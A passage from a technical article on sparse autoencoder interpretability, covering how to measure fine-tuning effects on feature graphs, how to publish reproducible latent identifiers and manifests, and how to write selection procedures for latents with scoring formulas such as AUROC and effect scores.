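| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

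SFT moved the graph clearly further from the base model than repeated SFT runs were from each other, and four runs on Llama 3.1 8B gave the same result. But two SFT runs were still more than half as far apart as either was from the base model, so someone who compared the base model with a single run would attribute many changes to SFT that a second run might not repeat. The change from DPO was at the edge of its run-to-run variation, with no consistent trend as training got longer. The change from GRPO can't be distinguished from its run-to-run variation, but the model did get better at its task, and a change common to all runs could still be small enough to fall within that variation.

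The number of runs limits how strong such evidence can be, regardless of the size of the effect. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than repeating the run does, so that the base model behaves like one more run. With k fine-tuning runs there are then k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints. Call a checkpoint the odd one out if it is further from every other checkpoint than any two of the others are from each other. Two checkpoints can't both be the odd one out. If A and B both were, then for any third checkpoint C, the distance from A to C would have to be larger than the distance from B to C, and also smaller. Each of the k + 1 checkpoints has the same chance of being the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base model is at most

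p ≤ 1/(k + 1).

Four runs can therefore give at best p = 0.20, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. The six pairs that four runs form don't lower this limit, because the pairs share runs. Chen and colleagues report that SFT moved the graph 17.8 standard deviations further than the average distance between two SFT runs, but they use this figure to describe the size of the shift, not its statistical significance. They later completed 20 SFT runs, and all of them fell outside the band, which gives a p of at most 1/21, or just under 0.05.

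The same limit applies to a single latent. A team might fine-tune its model four times and find that latent 4,217 is more active on citations in every fine-tuned model than in the base model. If the five checkpoints were interchangeable, the base model would still have the lowest value one time in five.

Chen and colleagues accept that the base model is not interchangeable with the runs, because all of them started from it, and call their null hypothesis a modelling choice. Comparing two kinds of fine-tuning avoids this problem and needs fewer runs. At 29 steps, the displacements of the four SFT runs and the four DPO runs did not overlap. If all eight runs were interchangeable, the chance of this would be 2 · 4! · 4!/8! = 1/35, or about 0.03. This shows that the two recipes differ, but not that either differs from the base model, and the recipes also used different learning rates.

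A displaced graph doesn't show that the model's computation has changed. Chen and colleagues found that perturbing the latents that appeared only in the SFT graph changed the model's output much more than perturbing random ones. But the effect of these latents, relative to that of latents that appeared only in the base graph, was no larger after SFT than before. An SAE with random directions also detected the SFT change when they compared that change with the GRPO band, so the trained dictionary was needed only to name what had changed.

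Rebuilding a graph on a different type of graphics processor moved it by about the distance between two fine-tuning runs. Chen and colleagues had originally found that none of the four DPO runs lay outside the band after 12 steps, two did after 29, and all four did after 60, which looked like a growing effect. When they rebuilt all the graphs on one type of processor, the trend disappeared and they withdrew that conclusion.

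## Publishing an index so that it can be looked up

A feature index is the right thing to publish when the SAE's weights are public and others are meant to re-run the result. The index needs to come with a record of the model, the software and the settings, because Chen and colleagues found that even changing the graphics processor can alter the measurements.

### How SAELens and Neuronpedia identify a latent

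SAELens is an open-source Python library for loading and training SAEs. The examples in its *Usage Guide* identify an SAE by two names, a release and an SAE identifier. For one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, these are "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical" and "layer_12/width_16k/canonical". The library finds the matching weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. The feature index is then a position in an array, counted from zero.

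According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an identifier has the form model@SAE:index, such as gpt2-small@6-res-jb:498. The SAE name is essential because the release that contains this latent, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, consists of 12 SAEs with about 25,000 latents each.

Neuronpedia's page for this latent also shows why a description can't replace the identifier. The page has two explanations, written by two different language models. Both are about references to a source or origin, but they are worded differently, and a third model could add another version.

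Neither system's identifier includes a version. If a repository's owner uploads new weights under an old name, the same two names can return a different SAE. Registry entries can also change. The SAELens changelog, in a copy hosted by Safety CLI, lists a correction to the recorded width of a Llama Scope SAE. The error didn't renumber any latents, because the weights determine their order, but it could have confused someone choosing an SAE by width.

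The software changes too. SAELens's loading function returns three values in an older version of the documentation and one in the current guide, so an old script may stop with an error. The SAE library *lm-saes* is now called llamascopium, according to its PyPI page. These changes are easy to notice, which makes them less serious than problems that produce plausible numbers from the wrong latent or the wrong input.

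### What the record needs

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| SAE repository and revision | The reader gets whatever weights are current on the day of the download. |
| File name and hash | The reader may open another SAE from the same repository, or an altered copy. |
| Release and SAE identifier | The reader has to guess which SAELens entry or Neuronpedia page belongs to the file. |
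| Model repository and revision | An updated model feeds different activations to the encoder. |
| Tokenizer revision and settings | The text may split into different tokens, which changes the activations and their positions. |
| Layer and site | The SAE may accept activations from the wrong place without an error. |
| Encoder formula and activation scaling | Every activity may be too high or too low. |
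| Numerical precision and hardware | The reader can't tell a rounding difference from a real one. |
| Index origin | Counting from one instead of zero leads to the neighbouring latent, which is unrelated. |
| Activation threshold | The reader can't recompute a claim such as "active on 92% of citations". |

The revision is the 40-character commit hash that Hugging Face assigns to each saved state of a repository, and a reader can use it to download that exact state. The SHA-256 hash is a 64-character fingerprint of a file's contents. A reader can use it to check that they have the right file, even if the original repository has disappeared and their copy comes from elsewhere.

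A different file hash doesn't prove that the latent is different. For example, dams2005 removed the optimizer state, which only matters for further training, before publishing *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*. The published files have different hashes from the original training checkpoints even if every encoder and decoder weight is the same. The published folders also contain a separate configuration file, which is worth hashing separately because it can hold settings that affect the result.

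Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one. The older SAELens documentation shows how to load an SAE for "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", which is the residual stream entering layer 8, counting from zero, and is the same as the residual stream leaving layer 7. A reader who sees only "layer 8" might well use the output of layer 8 instead. The SAELens documentation also warns that these names differ between software libraries, and that TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models, by default loads models in a way that changes the activations and may break an SAE.

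The encoder formula can differ between releases. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses public SAEs for Pythia whose training library subtracts the decoder offset b_dec from the activation before encoding it. The formula in the first section doesn't do this. For a latent with encoder row r and offset b, the two versions before σ are

r·h + b

r·(h − b_dec) + b = r·h + (b − r·b_dec).

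If r·b_dec is 1.5, a reader who forgets to subtract b_dec gets values that are 1.5 too high on every token, and the latent appears active on text where it should be inactive. A publisher can prevent this by giving b − r·b_dec as a single number.

Scaling causes a similar problem. Some training programs multiply all activations by a constant c so that their typical size suits the training settings. Suppose c is 0.5 and b is −2. On a citation where r·h = 6, the correct activity is 0.5·6 − 2 = 1. On an ordinary word where r·h = 3, the result is −0.5, so the latent is inactive. Without the scaling, the two values are 4 and 1, so the latent appears to detect ordinary words too. According to its changelog, SAELens began saving its estimate of this constant with SAE checkpoints. Publishers can also build the constant into the weights by multiplying the encoder row by c and dividing the decoder vector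 by c, which preserves the index but changes the file hash.

### Feature 27505

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) rely on indices more heavily than most authors. They study how reinforcement learning changes model properties that the reward doesn't target, using individual latents as examples. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and followed 15 latents of a public SAE: ten whose activity correlated with correct or incorrect answers before training, and five controls. They did not describe what any of the latents respond to, because their question didn't require it, so readers can identify the latents only by index.

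Their most detailed finding concerns latent 27505, which they call feature 27505. Its average activity fell in the first three training steps, and they split this change into two parts. The model wrote more solutions of the kind that activate the latent, which alone would have raised the average by about 0.10. But the latent became less active on the same solutions, which lowered the average by 0.14 to 0.16. The pattern appeared in all three training runs.

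Soubki and colleagues give the SAE repository, the file name, the layer (counting from zero), the site, the width, the encoder formula and the value of k. They score a solution by the latent's highest activation on any of the solution's tokens. These details are enough to find latent 27505 and measure it on new text. However, they state that the main experiments did not fix the revisions of the model or the SAE, and they had not released their code or a complete list of software versions.

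Only a follow-up check of the split gives revisions for the model and the SAE. It lists the first 12 characters of each commit hash, which is normally enough to identify one commit, and the numerical precision of both. The follow-up confirmed the direction of both effects with new samples, but one of the original estimates, −0.1507, was outside the new 95% interval of −0.1462 to −0.1397. Noise in the original estimate probably explains the difference, since its 512 solutions carried only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones. But without revisions for the main experiments, a reader can't completely rule out a changed file.

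Even a perfect record of the SAE would not let a reader repeat the training result exactly. The published seeds fix which problems the model saw, but not the starting values of the trained weights or the solutions the model wrote. A second team could re-run measurements of latent 27505 on the original model, but would have to train the model again to check how training affects the latent.

### A fuller manifest

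*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a much more complete record. It lists both repositories with full commit hashes for four combinations of model and SAE, and the accompanying data include file names and SHA-256 hashes. For the main test, on Llama 3.1 8B, it gives the GPU, the software versions and the precision of each part of the model. When the researchers repeated that test, every saved result was identical.

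They caution that this doesn't guarantee the same results on other hardware. They published enough data for readers to recompute the statistics from saved measurements, but not the internal files needed to replay the model runs exactly. They also did not redistribute any weights, so the hashes are of little use if a provider withdraws the files and nobody else has a copy. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* fixes the revisions of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library in its released code, which is more convenient because readers don't have to copy anything from an appendix.

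A latent that readers can find may still be unsuitable for a particular test. Zhang and colleagues took a pair of Gemma 2 2B latents from a public source. The model answered 125 of the 128 test inputs correctly, but the SAE's reconstruction was too inaccurate on all of them to meet the standard they had set, so they never tested what the latents do.

### Recognising the latent without its number

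The best protection against a lost file or a wrong index is to publish the latent's weights: the encoder row, the offset, the decoder vector and, for a JumpReLU SAE, the threshold. In Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 entries, these come to 4,610 numbers, or about 18 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. The full SAE with 16,384 latents takes about 300 megabytes. Saving the vectors separately is safer than explaining how to extract them, because SAELens stores the encoder matrix transposed, so the "encoder row" is a column there.

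For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, these numbers are enough to compute the latent's activity on any text, but in a TopK SAE a latent's activity also depends on the values of the other latents. With only the encoder row and offset of latent 27505, someone could compute its value on a token, but not whether 100 other latents had higher values, which would make it inactive. A record for a TopK latent therefore needs to include the whole SAE, or at least the k-th largest value on each example.

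The decoder vector alone doesn't determine the activity either. Zhang and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and compared the encoder's activities with those calculated by least squares for the best reconstruction. In one example, they transferred the contribution of 12 latents in Llama 3.1 8B from a sentence with a plural subject to one with a singular subject. Before the transfer, the model scored "is" 4.923 higher than "are". With the encoder's activities, the transfer put "are" ahead by 0.233. With the least-squares activities, scaled to give a change of the same total size, "is" stayed ahead by 0.034. They chose this example afterwards to illustrate the effect, which was uncommon. Across 304 inputs, the encoder's activities gave 175 successful transfers, 11 of which failed with the least-squares activities.

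With the decoder vector, a reader can search for the nearest latent in any other SAE fitted to the same site of the same model, even if the original SAE is unavailable. If the closest match has a high cosine similarity, the reader can then use the example texts to check whether the two latents are also active in the same places.

Such a search doesn't work directly with another model, because each model has its own coordinates. Suppose a second model performs the same computation as the first but stores every activation rotated by 90 degrees, with its later layers adjusted to match. A citation latent with the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) in the first model then corresponds to (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. The two latents have the same function, but the cosine between their vectors is 0. If the activations have different lengths, as with the 768 entries of GPT-2 and the 2,304 of Gemma 2 2B, the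 cosine can't be computed. Comparing the latents' activity on the same text, as Bricken and colleagues did for their Arabic-script latent, avoids the problem.

Fine-tuned models are an intermediate case because they start with the coordinates of the original, which can also make indices ambiguous. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, every SAE for a pretrained model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. "Latent 4,217" could therefore refer to either of two latents that share an origin and may look alike, and only the SAE and model identifiers distinguish them.

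### A record for latent 4,217

The following record is for the invented citation latent, and its names and values are also invented. A real record would give the hashes in full.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The latent is active on citations of court decisions. |
| SAE repository and revision | example-lab/legal-saes, commit 8c1d…e07a |
| File and hash | layer_12/width_16k/sae_weights.safetensors, SHA-256 51be…9d20 |
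| Release and SAE identifier | legal-saes-res, layer_12/width_16k |
| Model revision | example-lab/base-2b, commit a47e…11c3 |
| Tokenizer | Same repository and commit; adds a start-of-text token |
| Site | Residual stream leaving layer 12, counting from 0; blocks.12.hook_resid_post in TransformerLens |
| Encoder | JumpReLU applied to r·h + b; no subtraction of b_dec; scaling already in the weights |
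| Precision and hardware | Model in bfloat16, SAE in 32-bit; one A100 graphics processor; software versions in an attached file |
| Index | 4,217, counting from 0, in a range from 0 to 16,383 |
| Thresholds | Learned threshold 0.9; the paper counts the latent as active above 1.0 |
| Latent weights | Encoder row, offset and decoder vector in latent_4217.safetensors |
| Example texts | The 20 passages with the highest activity, and 20 drawn at random from passages with lower activity |

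The record also includes a few fixed inputs with the activity that a reader should expect:

| Input | Where to measure | Expected activity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483 (1954) | Last token of "483" | 7.4 | ±0.2 |
| People v. Example, 12 Cal. 4th 345 (1996) | Last token of "345" | 3.1 | ±0.2 |
| The U.S. team won by 34 points. | Every token after the start-of-text token | 0 | None |
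| He paid 347 dollars for the chair. | Every token after the start-of-text token | 0 | None |

The sentences without citations matter as much as those with them. A latent for the string "U.S." could pass the first test but would fail the third, and a latent for numbers would fail the fourth. The inputs also help reveal mistakes elsewhere in the record, because a reader who counts from one, uses the output of layer 11 or forgets a scaling factor will probably get at least one of the four values wrong.

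The tolerance depends on the numerical precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, and rounding differences can build up over several layers. Soubki and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.0001 when they reloaded a model checkpoint and measured the same solutions again, and they found none. On different hardware that limit could be too strict. A team can choose a tolerance by running its fixed inputs on two types of processor and with different batch sizes, then setting it slightly above the largest difference.

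The best inputs give the latent a value well away from its threshold. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.9, a tiny rounding difference can turn an activation just above 0.9 into 0, a change far larger than any sensible tolerance.

The team should also check that its inputs single out the latent. It can run all 16,384 latents on the four sentences, then run the SAE on the layers before and after the right one. If any other latent passes, or latent 4,217 passes at the wrong layer, the record needs more inputs. A copy of the latent's Neuronpedia data is also worth saving. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes a public interface for downloading features, explanations and activations, and complete exports for some SAEs.

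### Indices from unreleased SAEs

The best-known feature numbers belong to SAEs that outsiders have never been able to run. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., Anthropic, 2024) described latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, including 34M/31164353, which activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. "34M" refers to an SAE with about 34 million latents. Outsiders could look up latents in an online browser and read text that activated them. For a short time, they could also talk to a version of Claude in which Anthropic had fixed the bridge latent at a high activation.

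But Anthropic published neither the SAE's weights nor the model's. Nobody outside the company could measure how often or how strongly the latent was active on text that Anthropic hadn't selected, or compare its decoder vector with another. Nor could they re-derive the result by training their own SAE, since that requires the model's activations. If the SAE is private but the language model is public, others still can't use the index to re-run the analysis, but they can look for the same phenomenon in a new SAE.

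Goodfire offered more access to its SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, first publishing a map of the latents and an online service for steering the model with them. In its client software, each latent has a unique identifier, a label and its index in the SAE. Goodfire later released SAE weights on Hugging Face for layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of a smaller one. The identifier is useful only while the service supports it, but the index also works with released weights from the same SAE. A user who had saved a few activations from the service could compare them with the released SAE's output to check that an old index still refers to the same latent.

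Google DeepMind released the weights of Gemma Scope 2 together with a Neuronpedia demo. Since the Gemma 3 models are public too, outsiders can view a latent and recompute its activity. A company that can't release its SAE could still publish the SHA-256 hash of the weights. Readers couldn't recompute anything from the hash, but an auditor who later received access to the weights could confirm that they were the ones the company had used.

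## Writing a selection procedure that others can run

Readers who train their own SAE can't use a published index, but they can apply a published selection procedure. An instruction such as "pick the latent that best separates passages with citations from passages without" is too vague, because two teams could follow it on the same SAE and still pick different latents. For example, one might use a latent's highest activity in each passage and the other its average. A complete procedure specifies nine things:

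| Part | What to specify | Example for legal citations |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast data | The positive and negative texts, or a rule that generates them | 500 passages with a citation and 500 without, of equal length and from the same court opinions |
| Token positions | Where in the text to read the activity | Every token except the start-of-text token |
| Aggregation | How to get one number per text from many tokens | The highest activity on any token |
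| Score | The formula that ranks the latents | Share of positive texts on which the latent is active, minus the same share for negative texts |
| Filters | Which latents to discard, and at what stage | Before ranking, drop latents active on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary web text |
| Number kept | A fixed number of latents or a cut-off on the score | Every latent with a score of at least 0.3 |
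| Tie-breaking | How to order latents with equal scores | Higher average activity on positive texts first |
| Sign | Whether lower activity on positive texts also counts | No |
| Data split | Which texts serve for selection and which for testing | Test on 1,000 further passages from other court cases |

The negative texts matter as much as the positive ones. If the positive texts are passages with citations from court opinions and the negative texts are recipes, a latent for court opinions separates the two groups as well as a latent for citations does. Negative passages from the same opinions, with similar numbers and abbreviations but no citations, make a harder test.

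Differences in text length can also produce false detections. Suppose a latent is active on a random 1% of tokens and has nothing to do with citations. It will be active at least once in 63% of texts with 100 tokens (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and in 98% of texts with 400 tokens. If the positive texts have 400 tokens and the negative texts have 100, the latent gets a score of 0.35 and passes the cut-off. Averaging over tokens avoids this problem but dilutes short patterns. An activity of 5 on eight tokens of a 400-token passage averages only 0.1.

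The threshold for counting a latent as active has to make sense in other SAEs too. The record for latent 4,217 used a threshold of 1.0, which suits that SAE. In an SAE that scales its activations differently, 1.0 might be very high or very low. A threshold of zero avoids this problem.

Tied scores are common when there are few texts. With 100 positive and 100 negative texts, scores move in steps of 0.01, so dozens of latents can share the score at the cutoff of a top-300 list. Many sorting functions leave tied items in their original order, which here is index order. The same procedure could then select different latents if their arbitrary numbering changed.

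### Formulas for scoring latents

Let a_i(x) be the aggregated activity of latent i on text x. The simplest score is the difference in firing frequency:

D_i = p_i − q_i

Here p_i is the share of positive texts with a_i(x) above the threshold, and q_i is the same share for negative texts. This ignores how strongly the latent is active. The standardised mean difference takes strength into account:

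d_i = (m_i⁺ − m_i⁻) / √((v_i⁺ + v_i⁻)/2)

m_i⁺ and v_i⁺ are the mean and variance of a_i(x) on positive texts, and m_i⁻ and v_i⁻ are those on negative texts. Without the denominator, latents with a large activation scale would tend to win. A latent that is never active on any of the texts gives 0/0, so the procedure has to exclude such latents or add a small constant to the denominator.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how a latent ranks the texts. It is the probability that a random positive text has higher activity than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

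AUROC_i = P(a_i⁺ > a_i⁻) + ½ P(a_i⁺ = a_i⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the latent doesn't separate the groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. How ties are counted matters because most latents have zero activity on most texts. Suppose a latent is active on 78% of positive and 4% of negative texts, always at the same strength. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is ½(1 + 0.78 − 0.04) = 0.87. A program that counts ties as losses would return 0.75, and one that counts them as wins would return 0.99.

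Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a related score called selectivity:

sel_i = 2 · |U_i/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

U_i is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which counts the pairs in which the example from the first group has the higher activity. Dividing it by the number of pairs, n₁n₂, gives the AUROC. The score was used to find wing features distinguishing butterfly subspecies that mimic each other, taking each latent's highest activity anywhere in an image. Because the score uses an absolute value, a latent scores equally well whichever subspecies activates it. That suits a comparison between two subspecies, but in the citation example it would also give high scores to latents that are active only on passages without citations.

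These three scores measure when a latent is active, and Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, point to earlier evidence that such scores can miss latents that change the output in the desired way. An effect score instead removes the latent's contribution and measures the change in the output. Noël uses

E_i = KL( p(· | h) ‖ p(· | h − z_i d_i) ),

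where p is the model's next-token distribution and the KL divergence measures how far it moves.

Hoang and colleagues compare logits, which are the next-token scores before the model converts them to probabilities:

Δ_i = φ(ĥ − z_i d_i) − φ(ĥ)

φ is the rest of the model, up to the logits. Both terms start from the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, so both contain the same reconstruction error. Comparing φ(ĥ − z_i d_i) with the logits for the original activation h would mix the latent's effect with that error.

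Δ_i has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, so the procedure also needs a rule for reducing it to a single number. Averaging the vectors over texts can hide an effect. For example, if removing a latent changes two logits by (2, −2) on one text and by (−2, 2) on another, the average is zero, although each change has a length of 2.8. Hoang and colleagues found that few latents push the logits in the same direction in every context, so averaging the vectors' lengths is safer.

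An effect score also depends on how large a vector the test removes. In Noël's data, the median length of the removed vector ranged from 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents to 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. He compared the rarest latents of a trained SAE with latents of similar frequency in an SAE with random directions. The trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones by raw KL divergence, but about 1.69 times when he divided the divergence by the length of the removed vector. If the written procedure doesn't say whether to divide by length, someone who runs it could therefore get the opposite result.

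### A concept divided between two latents

Suppose a team trains two SAEs, A and B, on the same activations with different seeds. SAE A has one latent for citations. In SAE B, one latent is active on citations of federal courts and another on citations of state courts. The standardised mean difference and AUROC below assume that each latent always has the same strength when active:

| Latent | Active on positive texts | Active on negative texts | Difference | Standardised mean difference | AUROC |
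|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all citations | 78% | 4% | 0.74 | 2.28 | 0.87 |
| B, federal courts | 41% | 2% | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| B, state courts | 38% | 3% | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

A rule that keeps only the top latent returns the whole concept from A but only half of it from B. If B's two latents are never active on the same text, at least one of them is active on 79% of positive texts and 5% of negative ones, a difference of 0.74, the same as in A. With this rule, the team might miss this and conclude that B represents citations poorly.

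The top-one rule can also select a different one of B's two latents when the sample of texts changes. Their scores differ by 0.04, and with 500 texts of each kind the standard error of that difference is also about 0.04. If the percentages in the table were the true rates, the state-court latent would rank first in about one in six new samples of texts.

With a cut-off of 0.3 on the difference, the procedure returns one latent from A and both from B. Sampling error would push the state-court latent, whose true score is 0.35, below the cut-off in roughly 15% of samples if there were only 100 texts of each kind. If the SAE divided citations evenly among three latents, each would score about 0.25 and none would pass. A lower cut-off would include them, but it would also include latents only loosely related to citations.

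Another option is to build the set one latent at a time, counting a text as detected if any latent in the set is active on it. The procedure starts with the top latent, repeatedly adds the latent that most increases the set's difference, and stops when the gain falls below a threshold such as 0.1. In B, this selects the federal-court latent, which contributes 0.39, and then the state-court latent, which adds 0.35. A near-duplicate of the federal-court latent would add almost nothing, so this procedure would leave it out, while a simple cut-off would include it. The procedure would also find all three latents in the three-way split.

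### Contrast ranking followed by an effect filter

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, applied one procedure to SAEs with 16,384, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents, fitted to several Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. They were looking for latents that influence whether a model refuses a request. Their question was whether the geometry of the decoder vectors predicts how much a latent has to be amplified to increase refusals. The procedure has two stages:

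1. Compare how often each latent is active on prompts from SALADBench, a collection of safety-related questions, and on neutral text. Rank the latents by a "composite contrast score" and keep the top 300.
2. Clamp each of these latents, measure how far the model's output distribution moves, and discard latents with an effect below 0.01.

This procedure transfers easily to a new SAE because neither stage refers to an index. However, the methods section doesn't give a formula for the composite score, which seems to be more than a difference in firing frequency. When Khan and colleagues later measured which latents are active together, they found that some were never active on the 99 SALADBench prompts used for selection. Such a latent can't have a positive difference in firing frequency, so ranking by that difference alone would be unlikely to place it in the top 300.

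The fixed number also makes the first stage stricter for wider SAEs, because the top 300 latents are 1.8% of the narrowest SAE but only 0.2% of the widest. A fixed 300 covers less of each concept if wider SAEs divide concepts among more latents, but it keeps out the extra latents if they are merely unrelated. A cut-off on the score would instead return more latents from a wider SAE in both cases.

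The effect filter left 75 latents in one Gemma SAE, 113 in the Qwen SAE and all 300 in both Llama tests. Khan and colleagues suggest that the wider Llama SAE has more latents related to refusal. But an effect of 0.01 may also be easier to reach in one model than in another, in which case the filter did nothing for Llama. Exactly 100 latents remained in each of the other five Gemma tests. An effect threshold is unlikely to produce the same round number five times, so there was probably another limit that a second team would need to know.

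### Latents that are active on at least 90% of prompts

Hoang and colleagues looked for latents that support an operation, such as copying, whatever words it applies to. They call these latents "pointer-like", after pointers in programming, which are variables that refer to the place where a value is stored. They used four tasks: continuing a repeated sequence of random words, giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain words, applying rules about invented categories, and translating single words. For each task they collected 50,000 prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly, in 1,000 families of 50. All prompts in a family have elements in common, such as the template or the example answers.

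They read the latents' activity at the last token before the answer and counted any activity above zero. To be selected, a latent had to pass two rules:

- It is active on at least 90% of all prompts.
- In at least 90% of the families, it is active on at least 90% of the family's prompts.

A latent can pass either rule and fail the other. For example, a latent that is active on every prompt in 850 families and on 40% of the prompts in the other 150 is active on 91% of all prompts. It passes the overall rule but fails the family rule, because only 85% of families qualify. A latent that is active on 90% of the prompts in each of 900 families and on none in the other 100 passes the family rule but fails the overall rule, because it is active on only 81% of all prompts.

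A reader with the prompts can apply these rules to another SAE without ranking latents, breaking ties or choosing how many to keep. The rules selected between 4 and 78 latents for each task and SAE. The high threshold can miss relevant latents when an SAE divides a function among several, because each may be active on only some of the prompts. In the citation example, even SAE A's latent, at 78%, would fall below the threshold.

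The rules also use no negative texts, so a latent that is active at the end of nearly any prompt would pass. In the TopK SAE, four of the five latents selected for copying were also among the nine selected for labelling. Hoang and colleagues interpret such overlap as a shared component of learning from examples in the prompt, but some of these latents could respond to the prompt format or simply be active very often. Removing the selected latents did more damage than removing random latents with similar activity. This is evidence against frequent activity as the explanation for the sets as a whole, but it could still explain individual latents.

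The same study trained a mask over the SAE's latents to select latents for a factual task, identifying which country a city is in. This selected between 2,828 and 12,900 latents, depending on the SAE. When selection involves training, the procedure also needs to include the training settings and seed, since another run might produce a different mask.

### AUROC on one set of texts, testing on another

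*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* separates selection from testing more carefully. Its researchers trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the final activations of three small language models, using several ways of scaling those activations. They used labelled texts from three datasets, including AG News, which has four news topics, and IMDb, which has positive and negative film reviews. For each dataset, the SAEs trained on 2,400 texts, selection used another 600, and testing used 1,200 more. The researchers excluded duplicates across these groups, including texts that became identical after shortening. The procedure then runs as follows:

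1. Cut each text to 128 tokens, feed it to the model without any instructions, and read each latent's activity at the last token.
2. For each class, such as sports news, calculate every latent's AUROC for separating that class from all the others on the 600 selection texts, with ties counting half.
3. Keep the latent and sign with the highest AUROC. The sign records whether higher or lower activity indicates the class.
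4. Calculate the AUROC of that latent, with that sign, on the 1,200 test texts, and average the results over the classes.

These steps specify everything in the table of nine parts except a rule for choosing between two latents with exactly the same AUROC. The half-credit for tied texts doesn't provide that rule.

Repeating the procedure on SAEs with three seeds also showed how much the result varies. For AG News on the model SmolLM2-360M, the three test scores for one group of SAEs with 32 active latents per text averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.79 to 0.83.

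The researchers also applied the procedure to single coordinates of the activations, without an SAE. The best coordinate scored 0.87 on the same task, and coordinates beat the average SAE score in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity, sometimes by tiny margins. A selection procedure can therefore be easy to repeat and still return latents that are worse detectors than something simpler. This procedure also uses only the last token, so it could work poorly for other concepts. For example, it would miss a citation latent that is strongly active in the middle of a passage but inactive at the end.

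### The token that the SAE picks

Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at its most active token, which can differ between SAEs. Noël measured how often this happens in six published Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer. He matched the latents of each pair of SAEs by decoder similarity and compared their most active tokens. The tokens were the same for 30% to 48% of the matched latents, depending on the pair. Even among latents with nearly identical decoder vectors, the share reached only 60.2%.

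More text made the problem worse. In his own six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which shared a seed, the share of latents with the same most active token in any two SAEs fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as he increased the text from 96 to 1,536 sequences. A larger collection contains more places where a latent can be strongly active, so the same token is less likely to rank first in both SAEs.

The choice of token can greatly change the measured effect. In Noël's experiment, variation between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the results, more than the differences between latents and between SAEs combined. The token's position in the text and how strongly the latent activated there explained almost none of this variation, so there is no simple correction. A filter like the one in *Look Before You Steer* could keep a citation latent in one SAE and reject its close counterpart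 in another because the two tests used different tokens.

Measuring all the SAEs at the same tokens reduces their apparent disagreement about particular latents, but the size of the reduction depends on how the tokens are chosen. For each latent, Noël first chose the tokens where its lowest activation across the six SAEs was highest. Because this rule favours tokens on which the SAEs already agree, he tried a second rule that started with each SAE's top tokens for the latent and kept only those where it was active in all six. For Gemma 3 1B, a fifth of the original disagreement remained under the first rule and about half under the second.

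Both rules require access to all the SAEs at once, but readers will apply a published procedure to SAEs that don't exist yet. The procedure can instead define the positions by the text alone, such as "the last token of each citation", and average over many of them. This fixes the positions before anyone trains the next SAE, and a latent that is inactive there gets a score of zero.

The procedure needs a separate rule for special tokens. Models often have unusually large activations at the start-of-text token, and SAEs reconstruct these badly. Including that token changed the explained variance of a published Gemma Scope SAE from 0.863 to −3.5. If the procedure takes each latent's highest activity over all tokens, it could take the value at the start-of-text token for many latents in every text, and that value carries no information about citations.

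### Chance winners

An SAE has thousands of latents, so some will separate a small set of texts by chance. Suppose a team scores all 16,384 latents in an SAE on 20 positive and 20 negative texts, and that each latent is active on 10% of texts and unrelated to citations. Each latent has about a 0.2% chance of reaching a difference of 0.3, so about 35 would be expected to reach it. About one would be expected to reach 0.4, which is higher than either of SAE B's real citation latents scored. With 131,072 latents, about 280 would be expected to reach 0.3 and about nine to reach 0.4.

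With 500 texts of each kind, a difference of 0.3 would be almost 16 standard errors from zero, so almost no latents would be selected by chance. Using more texts is therefore better than raising the cut-off, which would also remove real latents that share a concept.

Testing on separate texts identifies the remaining latents that were selected by chance. For film reviews on SmolLM2-360M, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* selected the best of 1,024 latents in SAEs with eight active latents per text. On the test texts, these latents averaged an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Their scores on the selection texts can't have been below 0.5, because the procedure also chose the better sign for each latent. Reporting only the selection scores would have overstated the result.

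Trying several layers, SAEs or cut-offs adds more candidates. Beattie and colleagues' butterfly study compared the highest selectivity across two layers and several sparsity levels, and the earlier layer scored better. In a confirmatory test, these choices are part of the selection procedure, so a team should make them using the selection texts and open the test texts only afterwards.

### Selecting latents by their descriptions

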